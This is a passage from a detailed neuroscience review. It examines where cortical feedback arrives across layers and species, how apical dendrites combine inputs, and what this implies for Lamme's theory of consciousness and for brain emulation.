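Rats fit the summary best, since their feedback is densest in layers 1 and 6. The role of layer 6 is less clear in cats. *A strong direct link from the layer 3/4 border to layer 6*, a retrograde tracing study, examined the input to layer 6 of the cat's primary visual cortex and found little feedback, although substantial feedback had been expected. When the injections lay clearly inside the primary area, the neighbouring visual area contained only about 3% of the labelled cells, and no other higher visual area in the comparison contained more than 0.2%. "Feedback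 goes to layer 6" is therefore a poor description of what layer 6 mainly receives. But most input to any point in the cortex comes from nearby cells, so showing that cat feedback avoids layer 6 would require the same percentages for the other layers.

Inputs to V1 from non-visual areas also show the two-band pattern. *How 'visual' is the visual cortex?* describes inputs to mouse V1 from auditory cortex, a motor area and regions involved in attention and memory. They all largely avoid layer 4 and end mostly in layers 1 and 5/6, with small differences. The layer in which an axon ends is therefore not enough alone to tell whether it carries information about an object's shape or about the animal's own movement, a difference that should matter on the organising reading of Lamme's theory.

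### Layer 6 as a source, and what reaches layer 1

The evidence is stronger that layer 6 is an important source of feedback. In *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route for intra- and interhemispheric feedback* (2025), Weiler, Teichert and Margrie injected a retrograde virus through all layers of primary visual (V1), somatosensory or motor cortex, using six mice for each target. The virus labelled several hundred thousand cells per brain, about 80% of them in the same hemisphere as the injection. Of the cells that projected to V1 from sensory and motor areas in that hemisphere, on average about 38% were in layer 6, 25% in layers 2/3 and 19% in layer 5. Of those that projected from the opposite hemisphere, 42% were in layer 6 and 15% in layers 2/3.

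These results also show a problem with using source layers to infer direction. Several visual areas, including V1, projected to the somatosensory cortex with a feedforward pattern when they were in the same hemisphere, but with a feedback pattern when they were in the opposite one. V1 seems unlikely to rank below somatosensory cortex in one hemisphere and above it in the other. Connections between the hemispheres probably draw more heavily on layer 6 for some reason unrelated to rank.

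In mouse somatosensory cortex, the axons arriving from cells in layer 6a, the main part of layer 6, seem to end mostly below layer 1. For *Layer 1 of somatosensory cortex*, Ledderose and colleagues placed a retrograde dye on the surface of the brain, so that mainly axons ending in layer 1 would take it up. They discarded brains in which the dye had leaked deeper, which they detected by labelling in a thalamic nucleus whose axons end below layer 1. Of the labelled cells in the matching area of the opposite hemisphere, 61% were in layers 2/3, 37% in layer 5 and only 0.3% in layer 6a. When the researchers instead injected the dye through the depth of the cortex, it labelled more layer 6a cells, both in that matching area and in the secondary somatosensory area.

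That differs from the macaque scheme of Markov and colleagues, in which layer 6 cells project to layer 1 over long distances. The difference could be between species or between vision and touch, and no study covered here compares the two directly using the same method.

The dye experiment also shows that layer 1 receives more than feedback. Most of its input came from within the somatosensory area, where each brain had about 3,100 labelled cells, compared with about 370 in the matching area of the other hemisphere. Of the local cells, 40% were in layers 2/3, 29% in layer 5 and 13% in layer 6b, a thin sheet at the bottom of the cortex. Several thalamic nuclei also contributed. This complicates the two-input requirement. If an apical tuft receives local, thalamic and feedback signals together, a programmer cannot treat all input to the tuft as feedback. Input near the cell body is not purely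 feedforward either, because feedback to the deep layers arrives where the basal dendrites of layer 5 and layer 6 cells are.

### Looped cells

Two areas can project to each other even if no cell receives input back from the cells it contacts. For example, V2 might send feedback only to V1 cells that project elsewhere. Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021) ruled this out with a modified rabies virus in *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, the tracing work that Rockland cites.

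The researchers first injected V1 with viruses carrying two genes that stay off unless a particular enzyme is present. One gene makes a receptor that admits the modified rabies virus, and the other makes a protein that the rabies virus needs to spread. They then injected V2 with a virus that axon endings take up and that brings the enzyme back to the cell body. This switched on the genes only in V1 cells that project to V2. Finally, they injected the rabies virus into V1. It entered the cells with the active genes, moved backwards across one synapse and made the cells on the other side glow green.

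In three macaques, green cells appeared in V2, so the contacts are direct. On average, 54% of these V2 cells were in layer 5, 40% in layers 2/3 and 5% in layer 6. No green cells appeared in other areas that project to V1, and Siu and colleagues conclude that the loop is specific to the pair of areas. They also found direct contacts from one feedback cell to another.

The positive result is stronger than the negative one, because rabies virus reaches only some of a cell's inputs and could have missed sparse ones from V4 or MT. Its spread was also uneven, with about 23 labelled V2 cells for each starting cell in one animal and about two in the others. The small share of inputs from layer 6 is puzzling, because Rockland describes that layer as the most numerous source of V2 feedback. Perhaps layer 6 cells mostly contact other kinds of V1 cell, or perhaps the virus spreads into them poorly.

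Loops between individual cells exist in mice too, but Siu and colleagues cite studies in which only a fraction of projecting cells form them, possibly only in the deep layers. Some mouse evidence suggests loops through layer 1 as well. In *Interdigitating Modules for Visual Processing During Locomotion and Rest in Mouse V1* (2025), Meier, D'Souza and colleagues viewed layer 1 from above, where patches rich in one type of acetylcholine receptor alternate with gaps. Axons from LM clustered in the patches, as did the apical dendrites of V1 cells that project to LM. Axons from a secondary motor area were concentrated in the gaps, as were the dendrites of V1 cells that project to that area. Three other cortical areas showed the same kind of match. Overlapping branches need not form synapses, so this is weaker evidence than the rabies tracing, but such a consistent match would be surprising if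 the cells were not connected.

An emulation could send every feedback axon to the correct layer but choose its partner cells at random within that layer. It would meet the layer requirement, read literally, but lose the pairing between patches and projections, and probably many of the direct loops. An emulation that kept the list of which cell contacts which, but discarded the layers, would preserve the pairing and the loops. For the loop requirement, at least, which cells connect matters more than the layer where they connect.

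Rockland lists several temporal areas that project to V1 but receive no direct projection from it. They can still take part in a loop, because V1's signals reach them through V2 and V4. Lamme's theory does not obviously require the feedforward and feedback paths to have the same number of steps.

### What holds across species

The table gives the layers in which axons end. It leaves out the layers in which they start.

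| Species | Connection | Layers with the most endings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | Feedback, V2 to V1 | 1, upper 2, lower 5 and 6; some in 4B, little in 4A and 4C | Federer and colleagues |
| Macaque | Feedback, high areas to middle areas | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Markov and colleagues |
| Macaque | Feedback, high areas to low areas | Mainly 1 | Markov and colleagues |
| Macaque | Feedforward, low areas to middle areas | 3 and 4 | Markov and colleagues |
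| Macaque | Feedforward, low areas to high areas | 4 | Markov and colleagues |
| Macaque | Feedforward, V2 to MT | 4 and 1 | Rockland |
| Cat | Feedforward, primary visual cortex to areas 18 and 19 | 2/3, with much less in 4 | D'Souza and Burkhalter |
| Rat | Feedforward, V1 to higher areas | 2 to 5, about equally | D'Souza and Burkhalter |
| Rat | Feedback, higher areas to V1 | 1 and 6 | D'Souza and Burkhalter |
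| Mouse | Feedforward, V1 to higher areas | 3 and 5 | *Visuomotor interactions in the mouse forebrain* |
| Mouse | Feedback, higher areas to V1 | 1, 5 and 6 | D'Souza and colleagues |
| Mouse | Non-visual areas to V1 | 1 and 5/6 | *How 'visual' is the visual cortex?* |

Feedback reaches layer 1 in every row that concerns it and largely avoids layer 4, though macaque sublayer 4B is a partial exception. In the deep layers, feedback may favour layer 5, layer 6 or both, or it may hardly end there at all. Feedforward connections vary even more. The rule that they end mainly in layer 4 fits macaques well, but in cats, rats and mice they often end at least as densely in other layers. By Felleman and Van Essen's criteria, the cat's projection from primary visual cortex to area 18 would not count as feedforward, although it leads away from the eye.

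This variation is a problem for a strict layer requirement. If experience required feedback to end in exactly the same layers as in the macaque, healthy cats and mice would lack experience. A defender could reply that each emulation only has to match the brain it was copied from, but would then need to explain why a difference between two species is harmless when the same difference between a brain and its emulation is not. It would be more plausible to require only what the species share, which is that feedback reaches layer 1 and mostly avoids the layer where thalamic input arrives. That requirement is much weaker, and its appeal depends on whether arriving in layer 1 changes what feedback does.

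Tracing cannot determine what an input to the tuft does, because it shows which cells are connected but not how the connection affects them. According to Rockland, electron microscopy indicates that about 14% of the contacts made by V2 feedback axons in V1 are on inhibitory cells, so the same axon could excite one pyramidal cell and indirectly suppress its neighbour. Knowing the layer where an axon ends can also be misleading about which cells it affects. *Layer 1 of somatosensory cortex* reports that one class of layer 5 cells strongly excited the interneurons of layer 1 but had no measurable direct effect on the layer 1 tufts of another class of layer 5 cells. Finding the effect of an input requires recording from the cell that receives it.

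## Recordings from single cells: what input to the apical dendrites does

Feedback that ends in layer 1 would have very little effect on the body of a layer 5 cell if its signals only spread passively along the dendrites. Recordings from the dendrites show that they can also produce electrical spikes, which let input to the tuft change the cell's output a great deal. This happens only under fairly demanding conditions, which many pyramidal cells do not seem to meet.

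### Why distance should matter

Wilfrid Rall modelled the dendrite as a leaky electrical cable. As *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* explains, some of the current that enters at a synapse escapes through the membrane on its way to the cell body, so the voltage change becomes smaller and slower. For a steady voltage in a long, uniform cable,

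V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ),

where V₀ is the voltage at the synapse, x is the distance travelled and λ is a constant that depends on the cable. After one λ, 37% of the signal is left. After 3.7 λ, only about a fortieth is left, which is close to what Williams and Stuart (2002), in *Dependence of EPSP efficacy on synapse location in neocortical pyramidal neurons*, measured: distant inputs shrank more than 40-fold before they reached the cell body.

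This makes the anatomy of layer 1 puzzling. Suzuki and Aru point out in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* (2025) that layer 1 has the highest density of excitatory synapses of any cortical layer, which would be wasteful if those synapses did almost nothing.

Isolated inputs to synapses near the cell body can also have little effect on it, so the contrast with apical inputs is easy to exaggerate. Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) studied the basal dendrites of layer 2/3 cells in anaesthetised mice in *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*. They used a fluorescent protein to measure voltage in dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses, and an electrode to measure voltage in the cell body. When the cell was otherwise at rest, events of about 23 mV in the spines produced an average of only 0.6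 mV at the cell body, roughly 100 micrometres away, compared with the 2.7 mV predicted by a passive cable calculation. About 80% of these events had no detectable effect on the cell body.

A single synapse therefore has little effect, even when it is close to the cell body. Inputs to either end of the cell have to arrive together to have much effect, but the cell sums the inputs to each end in a different place, and they have to cross a different threshold.

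### Three thresholds between the tuft and the axon

In layer 5 cells, tuft input can reach the axon by setting off a series of spikes, each in a different part of the cell. The first is the NMDA spike, which depends on NMDA receptors, channels that open only if the transmitter glutamate has bound to them and the local voltage has already risen. Opening them raises the voltage further, which opens more of them. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, this feedback becomes self-sustaining and produces the spike.

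Larkum, Nevian and colleagues (2009), in *Synaptic Integration in Tuft Dendrites of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, recorded these spikes in brain slices, using electrodes on tuft branches up to about 900 micrometres from the cell body. When they gradually increased the stimulation of one branch, the response jumped. The spike was local, losing 86% of its size on the way to a neighbouring branch. Blocking NMDA receptors with a drug abolished it, but blocking sodium and calcium channels barely changed it.

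The second threshold is near the top of the apical trunk, where the tuft begins to branch. Injecting current there triggered a calcium spike, a large and long-lasting voltage change, in 39 of 43 recordings. Injecting current into the outer tuft branches did so in only 4 of 36. A single NMDA spike at its threshold never triggered a calcium spike in 20 attempts, but two active branches together could. An NMDA spike also reduced the injected current needed to trigger a calcium spike from 820 to 260 picoamperes.

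At the third threshold, the voltage from the calcium spike spreads down the trunk and makes the axon fire.

Larkum and colleagues then built a computer model of the cell to estimate how many synapses must be active to trigger a calcium spike. About 117 scattered over the tuft, or 2.9% of the total, were enough. Without NMDA receptors, input to the outermost branches would have needed about 5,550 synapses, more than those branches have, so the passive theory was right about a tuft that lacks these receptors.

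### Coincidence firing

Ten years earlier, Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, had found that each end of a layer 5 cell can make the other more likely to fire. In slices of rat somatosensory cortex, they placed electrodes on a cell's body and at two points on its apical dendrite. Through the upper electrode they injected a brief current shaped like a synaptic input. On its own, a weak current of this kind hardly affected the voltage at the cell body, which changed by 1.4 mV in one cell when 0.3 nanoamperes was injected 770 micrometres away.

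They then made the cell body fire a single spike just before the dendritic current. Spikes travel backwards up the apical dendrite as well as forwards along the axon. When the back-propagating spike met the dendritic input, the two together triggered a calcium spike, and the cell fired two or three times at about 100 spikes per second. This happened in all 27 cells they tested. On average, triggering a calcium spike took half as much dendritic current as it did without the back-propagating spike.

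The dendritic threshold was lowest when the input came 3–7 milliseconds after the somatic spike, with a sharp minimum at 5. Between 10 and 130 milliseconds after the spike, the threshold was slightly higher than if the cell had not fired. Matthew Larkum's later review, *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations*, gives a window of 30 milliseconds for this experiment, but the original measurements support a much narrower one.

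The review also reduces the mechanism to a rule for brief inputs, with *a* as the input near the cell body and *b* as the input to the tuft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cell body has a threshold of 6 and the tuft has a threshold of 10, which falls to 5 if the cell body has just fired.

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | One spike |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
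| 7 | 6 | 13 | A burst of three |
| 13 | 0 | 13 | One spike |

The last two rows have the same sum but different outputs, so a point neuron could not reproduce both. The rule is one example of what would meet the two-input requirement.

Evidence from the primary visual cortex (V1) is similar but less direct. Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues (2015), in *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded signs of dendritic calcium spikes in slices of mouse V1 and fitted a detailed model to the recordings. In the model, activating 175 basal synapses produced one spike and activating 100 tuft synapses produced none, but activating both sets together produced a burst of four. Halving the calcium conductance in the apical dendrites reduced the burst to a single spike.

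Shai and colleagues also looked for a simple formula that would reproduce the model cell's firing rate. Adding a function of the basal input to a function of the tuft input worked less well than

rate = M(*b*) × S(*a* − T(*b*)),

where S is an S-shaped curve. More tuft input raises M, the highest rate the cell can reach, and lowers T, the basal input it needs for fast firing. Multiplying two independent functions also worked less well. The advantage of the formula shrank when they removed most of the calcium conductance, which suggests that dendritic spikes are what make it necessary.

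The slice experiments leave some doubt about how often input from real synapses has this effect. When Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann stimulated fibres in layer 1 instead of injecting current, pairing the input with a somatic spike produced a full calcium spike in only 3 of 10 cells. In the others, the calcium spike was smaller or absent until the researchers weakened inhibition with drugs. However, *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) reports calcium spikes in the apical dendrites of living rats during whisker stimulation.

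### Feedback from LM to V1 in living mice

The slice experiments used injected current or stimulated unidentified fibres, so they do not show that feedback from a particular area engages active dendrites. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, by Mehmet Fişek and colleagues, tests this for the projection from LM to V1 in living mice, using layer 5 cells that project to other cortical areas.

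The researchers first mapped the effect of feedback on whole cells. They made layer 5 cells in V1 and LM sensitive to light, and gave them a protein that glows when calcium enters, as it does when a cell fires. They then used a laser to activate groups of 6–14 cells in LM while the mouse viewed a moving pattern, and compared the responses of V1 cells with and without the laser. On average across 129 groups, stimulation increased the responses of 1.3 V1 cells and reduced those of 1.7, but increased activity in about 94 cells within LM. Feedback from a few cells therefore has a weak effect, at least when measured this way.

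Stimulating LM cells was relatively more likely to reduce activity in V1 cells that responded to the same part of the visual field, and relatively more likely to increase it in V1 cells that responded to a more distant part, though the two groups overlapped widely. In the example of a door, LM activity caused by one stretch of the edge would tend to reduce activity in V1 cells that respond to that stretch and increase it in V1 cells that respond to the surroundings.

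If helpful feedback comes mainly from the surroundings, stimuli there should activate the tuft. To test this, Fişek's group labelled so few cells that they could follow single tuft branches in layer 1. They saw 50 local calcium events, in 13 of the 24 branches they imaged. Each event covered about 11 micrometres of dendrite on average, similar to NMDA spikes in slices. The events were most common when a pattern covered everything *except* the part of the visual field that the cell normally responds to. They were significantly rarer with small central patterns, but not significantly rarer with a pattern covering the whole field.

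The most direct test combined the two methods by stimulating LM cells while imaging V1 tufts. Activating groups of 25 LM cells lowered average calcium in the V1 dendrites. The researchers therefore searched for individual excitatory connections and confirmed 34 spines in 26 V1 cells that responded reliably to LM stimulation. In 4 of those 26 cells, the stimulation sometimes triggered a local event in the tuft. It also raised calcium in the branch with the responding spine by about 11% relative to another part of the dendrites.

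This shows that feedback from LM can engage active dendrites in the living brain, but not that feedback normally changes what V1 cells do in this way. The events were rare, and the researchers could not be sure they were NMDA spikes because they measured calcium, not voltage. They also did not show that the local events changed the cell's firing, and in the slices one NMDA spike was not enough to do that. Feedback also reaches basal dendrites, so the increases in V1 activity could have come partly from there.

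It is also unclear how independently the tuft acts. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* reports that calcium signals in the tuft and the cell body are closely linked, although about 40% of somatic events fade on the way to the tuft. Neither visual stimulation nor running changed the link. By contrast, Fişek's group found that in 30 of 57 cells, larger stimuli increased the tuft's signal beyond what activity in the cell body predicted. These results may be compatible, because the tuft's signal could be closely linked to the cell body's overall and still have a smaller part that depends on the stimulus. But they suggest that the tuft and the cell body are less separate in a behaving animal than the two-threshold rule implies.

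### Inhibition of the apical dendrites

The drop in dendritic calcium probably reflects inhibitory cells that feedback recruits, though Fişek's group did not identify them. Such cells can strongly affect coincidence firing. In 1999, Larkum and colleagues recorded from five pairs of cells, each an inhibitory cell connected to a layer 5 cell. In every pair, a single spike in the inhibitory cell abolished the layer 5 cell's calcium spike and burst but did not affect its first spike, which started in the axon. Stimulating inhibitory fibres could block the burst up to 400 milliseconds later, so inhibition lasts far longer than the few milliseconds within which the two inputs must coincide.

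Larkum names two kinds of cell that target pyramidal dendrites: neurogliaform cells, which are common in layer 1, and Martinotti cells, which lie deeper and send their axons up to it. The balance between excitation and inhibition also changes with behaviour. When mice ran, Fişek's group measured more glutamate (an excitatory transmitter) and more GABA (an inhibitory one) in layer 1. Input to the apical dendrites became less effective at driving V1 cells, while input to the basal dendrites became more effective.

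The effect of inhibition therefore depends on where it arrives, as much as the effect of excitation does. Inhibition on the tuft can reduce a burst to a single spike without silencing the cell. An emulation that subtracted all inhibition from a single total for the cell would not reproduce this.

### What layer 6 does with its input

Some feedback ends in layer 6, where its effects are likely to be very different. Olsen, Bortone and colleagues (2012), in *Gain control by layer six in cortical circuits of vision*, activated layer 6 cells in mouse V1 with light. Visual responses in the layers above became weaker, but the cells there kept their tuning to the orientation of edges. Layer 6 therefore controlled gain, which is how strongly cells respond, rather than what they respond to. It did this through its axons to the thalamus and, to a substantial degree, through its axons within the cortex.

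The experiment drove layer 6 cells directly, so it shows what they do when active, but not how strongly feedback from higher areas activates them. Feedback strong enough to excite these cells would probably reduce activity across a patch of V1, whereas feedback to a tuft branch may help a single cell fire.

An emulation would need different details to reproduce these two effects. The effect of layer 6 depends on which cells receive the feedback, so a network of point neurons could reproduce it with the right connections. The effect on the tuft also depends on where on the cell the feedback arrives.

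### Cells without a strong apical mechanism

Even layer 5 pyramidal cells of one type do not all show coincidence firing. Galloni, Laffere and Rancz (2020), in *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons*, compared thick-tufted layer 5 cells from two neighbouring visual areas of the mouse. They blocked one type of inhibitory receptor to make bursts easier to produce, then paired a somatic spike with stimulation of layer 1. In V1, 10 of 21 cells fired a burst of at least three spikes, compared with only 1 of 18 in the medial part of the secondary visual cortex.

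The cells in the secondary area had shorter apical trunks, 313 micrometres on average against 409 in V1. In the group's simulations, longer trunks made calcium spikes more likely, even though more of the signal is lost along them, because a back-propagating spike became broader as it travelled up the trunk and kept the tuft's voltage high for longer. In a simplified version of the model, trunks shorter than about 350 micrometres never produced a calcium spike, no matter how many calcium channels the researchers added.

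The mechanism is best documented in cells that are not the ones most obviously involved in Lamme's loops. *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* distinguishes thick-tufted cells, which project to structures below the cortex, from thin-tufted cells, which project to other cortical areas. Researchers have studied thick-tufted cells far more because their wide apical dendrites are easy to record from. A loop between V1 and V2 has to run through cells that project within the cortex. Fişek's group studied such cells, but found only occasional local events and did not test for coincidence firing.

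Many of the cells that project within the cortex are in layers 2 and 3, and their apical dendrites seem to work differently. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) imaged voltage in several branches and the cell body at once, in the whisker area of mice. Voltage rose and fell together across the apical branches, even when they were more than 300 micrometres apart, though less closely in awake mice than in anaesthetised ones. Brief local events occurred about three times a minute in awake mice but never triggered a spike in the cell body. Wong-Campos and colleagues conclude that these dendrites behave largely as one electrical compartment.

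An older rat study, *Spread of dendritic excitation in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons* (1999), reports that back-propagating spikes do not spread far into the apical dendrites. Wong-Campos and colleagues describe the spread as efficient, but they also found that the spikes fell to about 37% of their size over 211 micrometres, so the two accounts may differ less than their wording suggests. Neither study stimulated feedback axons. But if layer 2/3 cells do act mostly as single compartments, a point neuron could be a tolerable model of them, and modelling feedback separately would matter mainly in layer 5.

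### Human cells

Most of this evidence comes from rats and mice, and human dendrites are larger. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a human layer 2/3 cell total about 11.6 millimetres in length, compared with 5.5 in rodents. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes the first electrode recordings from human cortical dendrites, which showed that these dendrites also carry back-propagating spikes and can produce fast calcium spikes.

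However, the apical tuft and cell body may be harder to couple in human layer 5 cells. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes these cells as less excitable than those of rodents, with distant dendrites that are more isolated from the cell body. In mice, longer trunks make coupling stronger, which would predict the opposite, so length cannot be the whole explanation. A more isolated tuft might do more of its own processing before it affects the cell body, or it might matter less.

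In the upper layers, some features of human cells appear to compensate for their larger size. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that signals weaken with distance in much the same way in human and rodent layer 2/3 cells, and that human membranes may store less charge, which would reduce signal loss. But *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* cites evidence that human layer 2/3 cells produce NMDA spikes much less readily than rodent cells do, probably because their dendrites are thicker. An emulation of a human brain therefore could not simply use rules for dendrites taken from rats. If experience required coincidence firing exactly as it occurs in rat slices, we could not be sure that humans met the requirement.

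### Position on the cell and position in the cortex

The recordings show that an input's effect can depend on where it reaches the cell. In some layer 5 cells, input to the tuft that has almost no effect alone can turn one spike into a burst if the cell body has just fired. But the layer that receives the input does not determine this effect by itself. The length of the trunk, the channels in the membrane, timing and inhibition also matter. Galloni stimulated thick-tufted cells in the same layer in two visual areas, and about half of the cells in V1 produced bursts, while almost none in the other area did.

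This favours the two-input requirement over the layer requirement. An emulation could put every synapse in the correct layer and still get the output wrong if it gave all its cells the same dendrites. It would keep the effect without the layers if it gave each cell the right compartments and the right rules for combining them.

Coincidence firing is probably not sufficient for experience, because it occurs in slices of rat cortex a fraction of a millimetre thick, which few people would regard as conscious. It might still be necessary. General anaesthesia weakens the spread of activity from the tuft to the cell body, as Suzuki and Aru describe, but it also changes many other things.

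## Recordings across the layers in perceiving animals and people

Researchers have studied when feedback reaches each layer during perception by recording across the full depth of the cortex in monkeys, and by scanning people finely enough to separate the surface of the cortex from its deeper parts. The monkey recordings agree fairly well with the tracing studies, but the human scans agree less well, partly because their results vary with the task and the scanning method.

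### From voltages to currents

A laminar probe is a thin shaft with electrical contacts along its length. In *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory on activity* (2017), van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema lowered a probe with 24 contacts, spaced 100 micrometres apart, into V1 at right angles to the surface so that it crossed all the layers. Each contact records the spikes of nearby cells and the local field potential, which consists of slower voltage changes that come largely from synapses.

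The slower signal is hard to locate, because voltage spreads through the tissue. Researchers therefore calculate the *current-source density*, which estimates where current enters and leaves cells. *Feedforward attentional selection in sensory cortex* gives the usual formula:

CSD(d) = −σ [x(d − z) + x(d + z) − 2x(d)] / z²,

where x(d) is the voltage at depth d, z is the distance between contacts and σ is the conductivity of the tissue. Suppose that three neighbouring contacts read −10, −30 and −10 microvolts. The part in brackets is −10 − 10 + 60 = 40, so the density at the middle contact is negative. This is a *sink*, a place where current flows into cells, as it does at active excitatory synapses. If the contacts read −10, −20 and −30 instead, the brackets give zero. The middle contact still has a voltage, but the voltage has merely spread there from elsewhere.

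The method has several limits. A strong sink can hide a weak one, which is why van Kerkoerle's group could see thalamic input arriving in layer 4C but not the weaker thalamic input to layer 6. A sink shows where the active synapses are, not where the cell bodies are, so a sink in layer 1 may lie on the tufts of layer 5 cells. It also doesn't show where the axons came from. The layer borders are estimates too. Researchers place them mainly by finding the earliest sink, as in *High-Resolution Laminar Identification in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex Using Neuropixels Probes*, and "layer 5" then means a certain distance below that sink.

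### Figures and traced curves in monkeys

In *Distinct Roles of the Cortical Layers of Area V1 in Figure-Ground Segregation*, Self, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2013) studied the late figure signal that Lamme treats as a sign of recurrent processing, recording from all layers of V1 while monkeys separated a figure from its background. Responses began 40 milliseconds after the image appeared, in layers 4 and 6, which both receive thalamic input. At about 70 milliseconds, the figure's edges produced extra synaptic current and stronger responses in upper layer 4 and the superficial layers. About 30 milliseconds later, input arrived in layers 1, 2 and 5, and activity increased across the whole figure, including its interior.

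Self and colleagues attribute the second phase to horizontal connections and the third to feedback. The order fits Lamme's theory well. However, they identified the third phase as feedback partly because of the layers in which it arrived, so it is not independent evidence that feedback arrives in those layers. The pattern may also differ between species. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity* traces the extra activity for figures to input in layer 2/3.

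The 2017 experiment by van Kerkoerle's group used a more demanding task. Two monkeys looked at a central point while four curves appeared, each ending in a green circle. Only the target curve formed an unbroken path from the central point to its circle, and after a delay the monkey had to look at that circle. The recorded cells responded to a piece of curve that stayed the same across trials. A short segment far outside their receptive field (the part of the scene to which they normally respond) determined whether that piece belonged to the target curve or to a distractor.

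At first, the cells responded equally in both cases. Between 200 and 750 milliseconds, they fired more if the piece belonged to the target curve, and the increase was larger in the superficial and deep layers than in layer 4. Subtracting the current-source density for distractors from that for targets left two sinks, one in the superficial layers and one in layer 5.

In other blocks of trials, the curves disappeared after 150 milliseconds, so the monkeys had to trace them from memory. They were nearly as accurate as before. Cells at the target curve's former location continued to fire slightly more, and the sinks formed almost the same pattern. Flashing a chequerboard over that location abolished the difference in firing, which returned about 200 milliseconds after the chequerboard disappeared. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues think higher areas probably stored the curve and restored the pattern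 in V1 through feedback.

### What the monkey results say about combining inputs

The sinks were about equally strong whether or not the curve was visible, but the effect on firing was larger when the curve was visible. Similar feedback apparently had a larger effect when combined with feedforward input, as one would expect if V1 cells amplify their basal input when the tuft is active.

But a simple threshold could have the same effect. If a point neuron has a threshold of 10, feedback of 4 adds 4 to its firing rate when the feedforward input is 12, but only 1 when it is 7, because the first 3 only bring the input up to the threshold. So the result is compatible with the two-input requirement but does not support it over a simple threshold.

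The memory trials are also hard to explain by amplification. Petro and Muckli point out that the cortex can keep a sensory representation during working memory, when there is no feedforward input near the cell body to amplify. Spontaneous firing might supply some input. Otherwise, feedback must be able to raise firing a little on its own.

The sinks are probably not a sign of seeing. In the attention task, the target and distractor curves were both in plain view, and the monkeys presumably saw both, but only the target mattered for the task. In the memory task, the sinks were just as strong with no curve on the screen. If the monkeys had any visual experience of the missing curve, it was probably closer to imagery than to sight. The figure-ground results may be more relevant to perception, since van Kerkoerle and colleagues note that the visual system also separates figures from backgrounds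 when attention is elsewhere.

### Context signals under anaesthesia

More recent recordings complicate the link between this kind of input and experience. In *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, Zhu and colleagues used Neuropixels probes, which have hundreds of contacts and can record well over a hundred single cells at once. They studied *border ownership*, the tendency of some cells to respond differently to the same edge depending on which side of it the object lies.

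Two anaesthetised macaques were shown large squares with one edge crossing the cells' receptive fields. The square could lie on either side of that edge, but the image around the edge was the same in both cases, so only more distant parts of the scene indicated which side the square was on. Of 621 cells, 133 (21%) responded differently depending on the side, about the same share as in awake monkeys. The effect occurred in every group of layers, including in 23% of the cells in layer 4C.

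The group then examined pairs of cells, one in layer 4 and one above or below it, to see which tended to fire first. They compared responses to the squares with responses to small gratings that mostly stayed within the receptive fields. With the squares, layer 4's lead over layers 2/3 was smaller and the deep layers' lead over layer 4 was larger. Border ownership was stronger in pairs where the cell outside layer 4 led more. Signals about context seem to enter above and below layer 4 and then spread into it, so feedback's effects reach beyond the layers where it ends.

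The analysis did not separate feedback from horizontal input. Zhu and colleagues consider feedback the more likely source, because border ownership emerges only 10–35 milliseconds after a cell's first response, and horizontal fibres seem too slow for that. If they are right, feedback can change V1 activity in an animal that presumably has no experience. This does not fit easily with Lamme's contrast between awake and anaesthetised animals.

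A defender of Lamme can reply that anaesthesia does suppress the later signal that fills in a figure, which appears about 55 milliseconds after the first response. On this view, border ownership may need only a brief, automatic exchange that is too weak or too short for experience. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the strength or duration of recurrence the important factor and gives the layers no special role, since feedback presumably ends in the same places in both conditions.

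### Measuring depth in the human brain

Researchers rarely have a medical reason to put laminar probes into a healthy person's visual cortex, so most human evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The human cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick on average (Demirayak, Deshpande and Visscher, 2022, *Laminar functional magnetic resonance imaging in vision research*). Scanners with very strong magnets can measure blocks of tissue, or voxels, 0.8 millimetres across, so about three voxels span the cortex. Studies often divide the cortex into six depths, but these are not the six anatomical layers, and neighbouring depths may share voxels.

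The main weakness is that blood drains towards large veins at the surface and carries the oxygen signal with it. Activity in layer 5 can therefore increase the signal measured above it. In cats and monkeys, signals from gradient echo, the most common type of scan, peaked at the surface, while those from another type, spin echo, peaked in layer 4. This bias is particularly a problem for research on feedback, because feedback should also produce activity near the surface.

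Scans that measure blood volume instead of oxygen reduce the problem by locating activity more precisely, but Demirayak and colleagues cite estimates that these scans' contrast relative to noise is only 20–60% of the usual level. Researchers can also test whether the pattern of activity at each depth indicates what the person was looking at. A stronger signal from veins does not by itself produce an informative pattern, although draining blood could still carry some information upwards from deeper layers.

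### Hidden scenes, illusions and imagery

Muckli, De Martino and colleagues took the second approach in *Contextual Feedback to Superficial Layers of V1* (2015). Four people viewed three scenes, such as a car on a street, with the lower right quarter either visible or behind a white mask. The researchers analysed the part of V1 that responds to that quarter. When the quarter was masked, this part of V1 received the same white input for every scene, so any difference in its response between scenes had to come from the rest of the scene.

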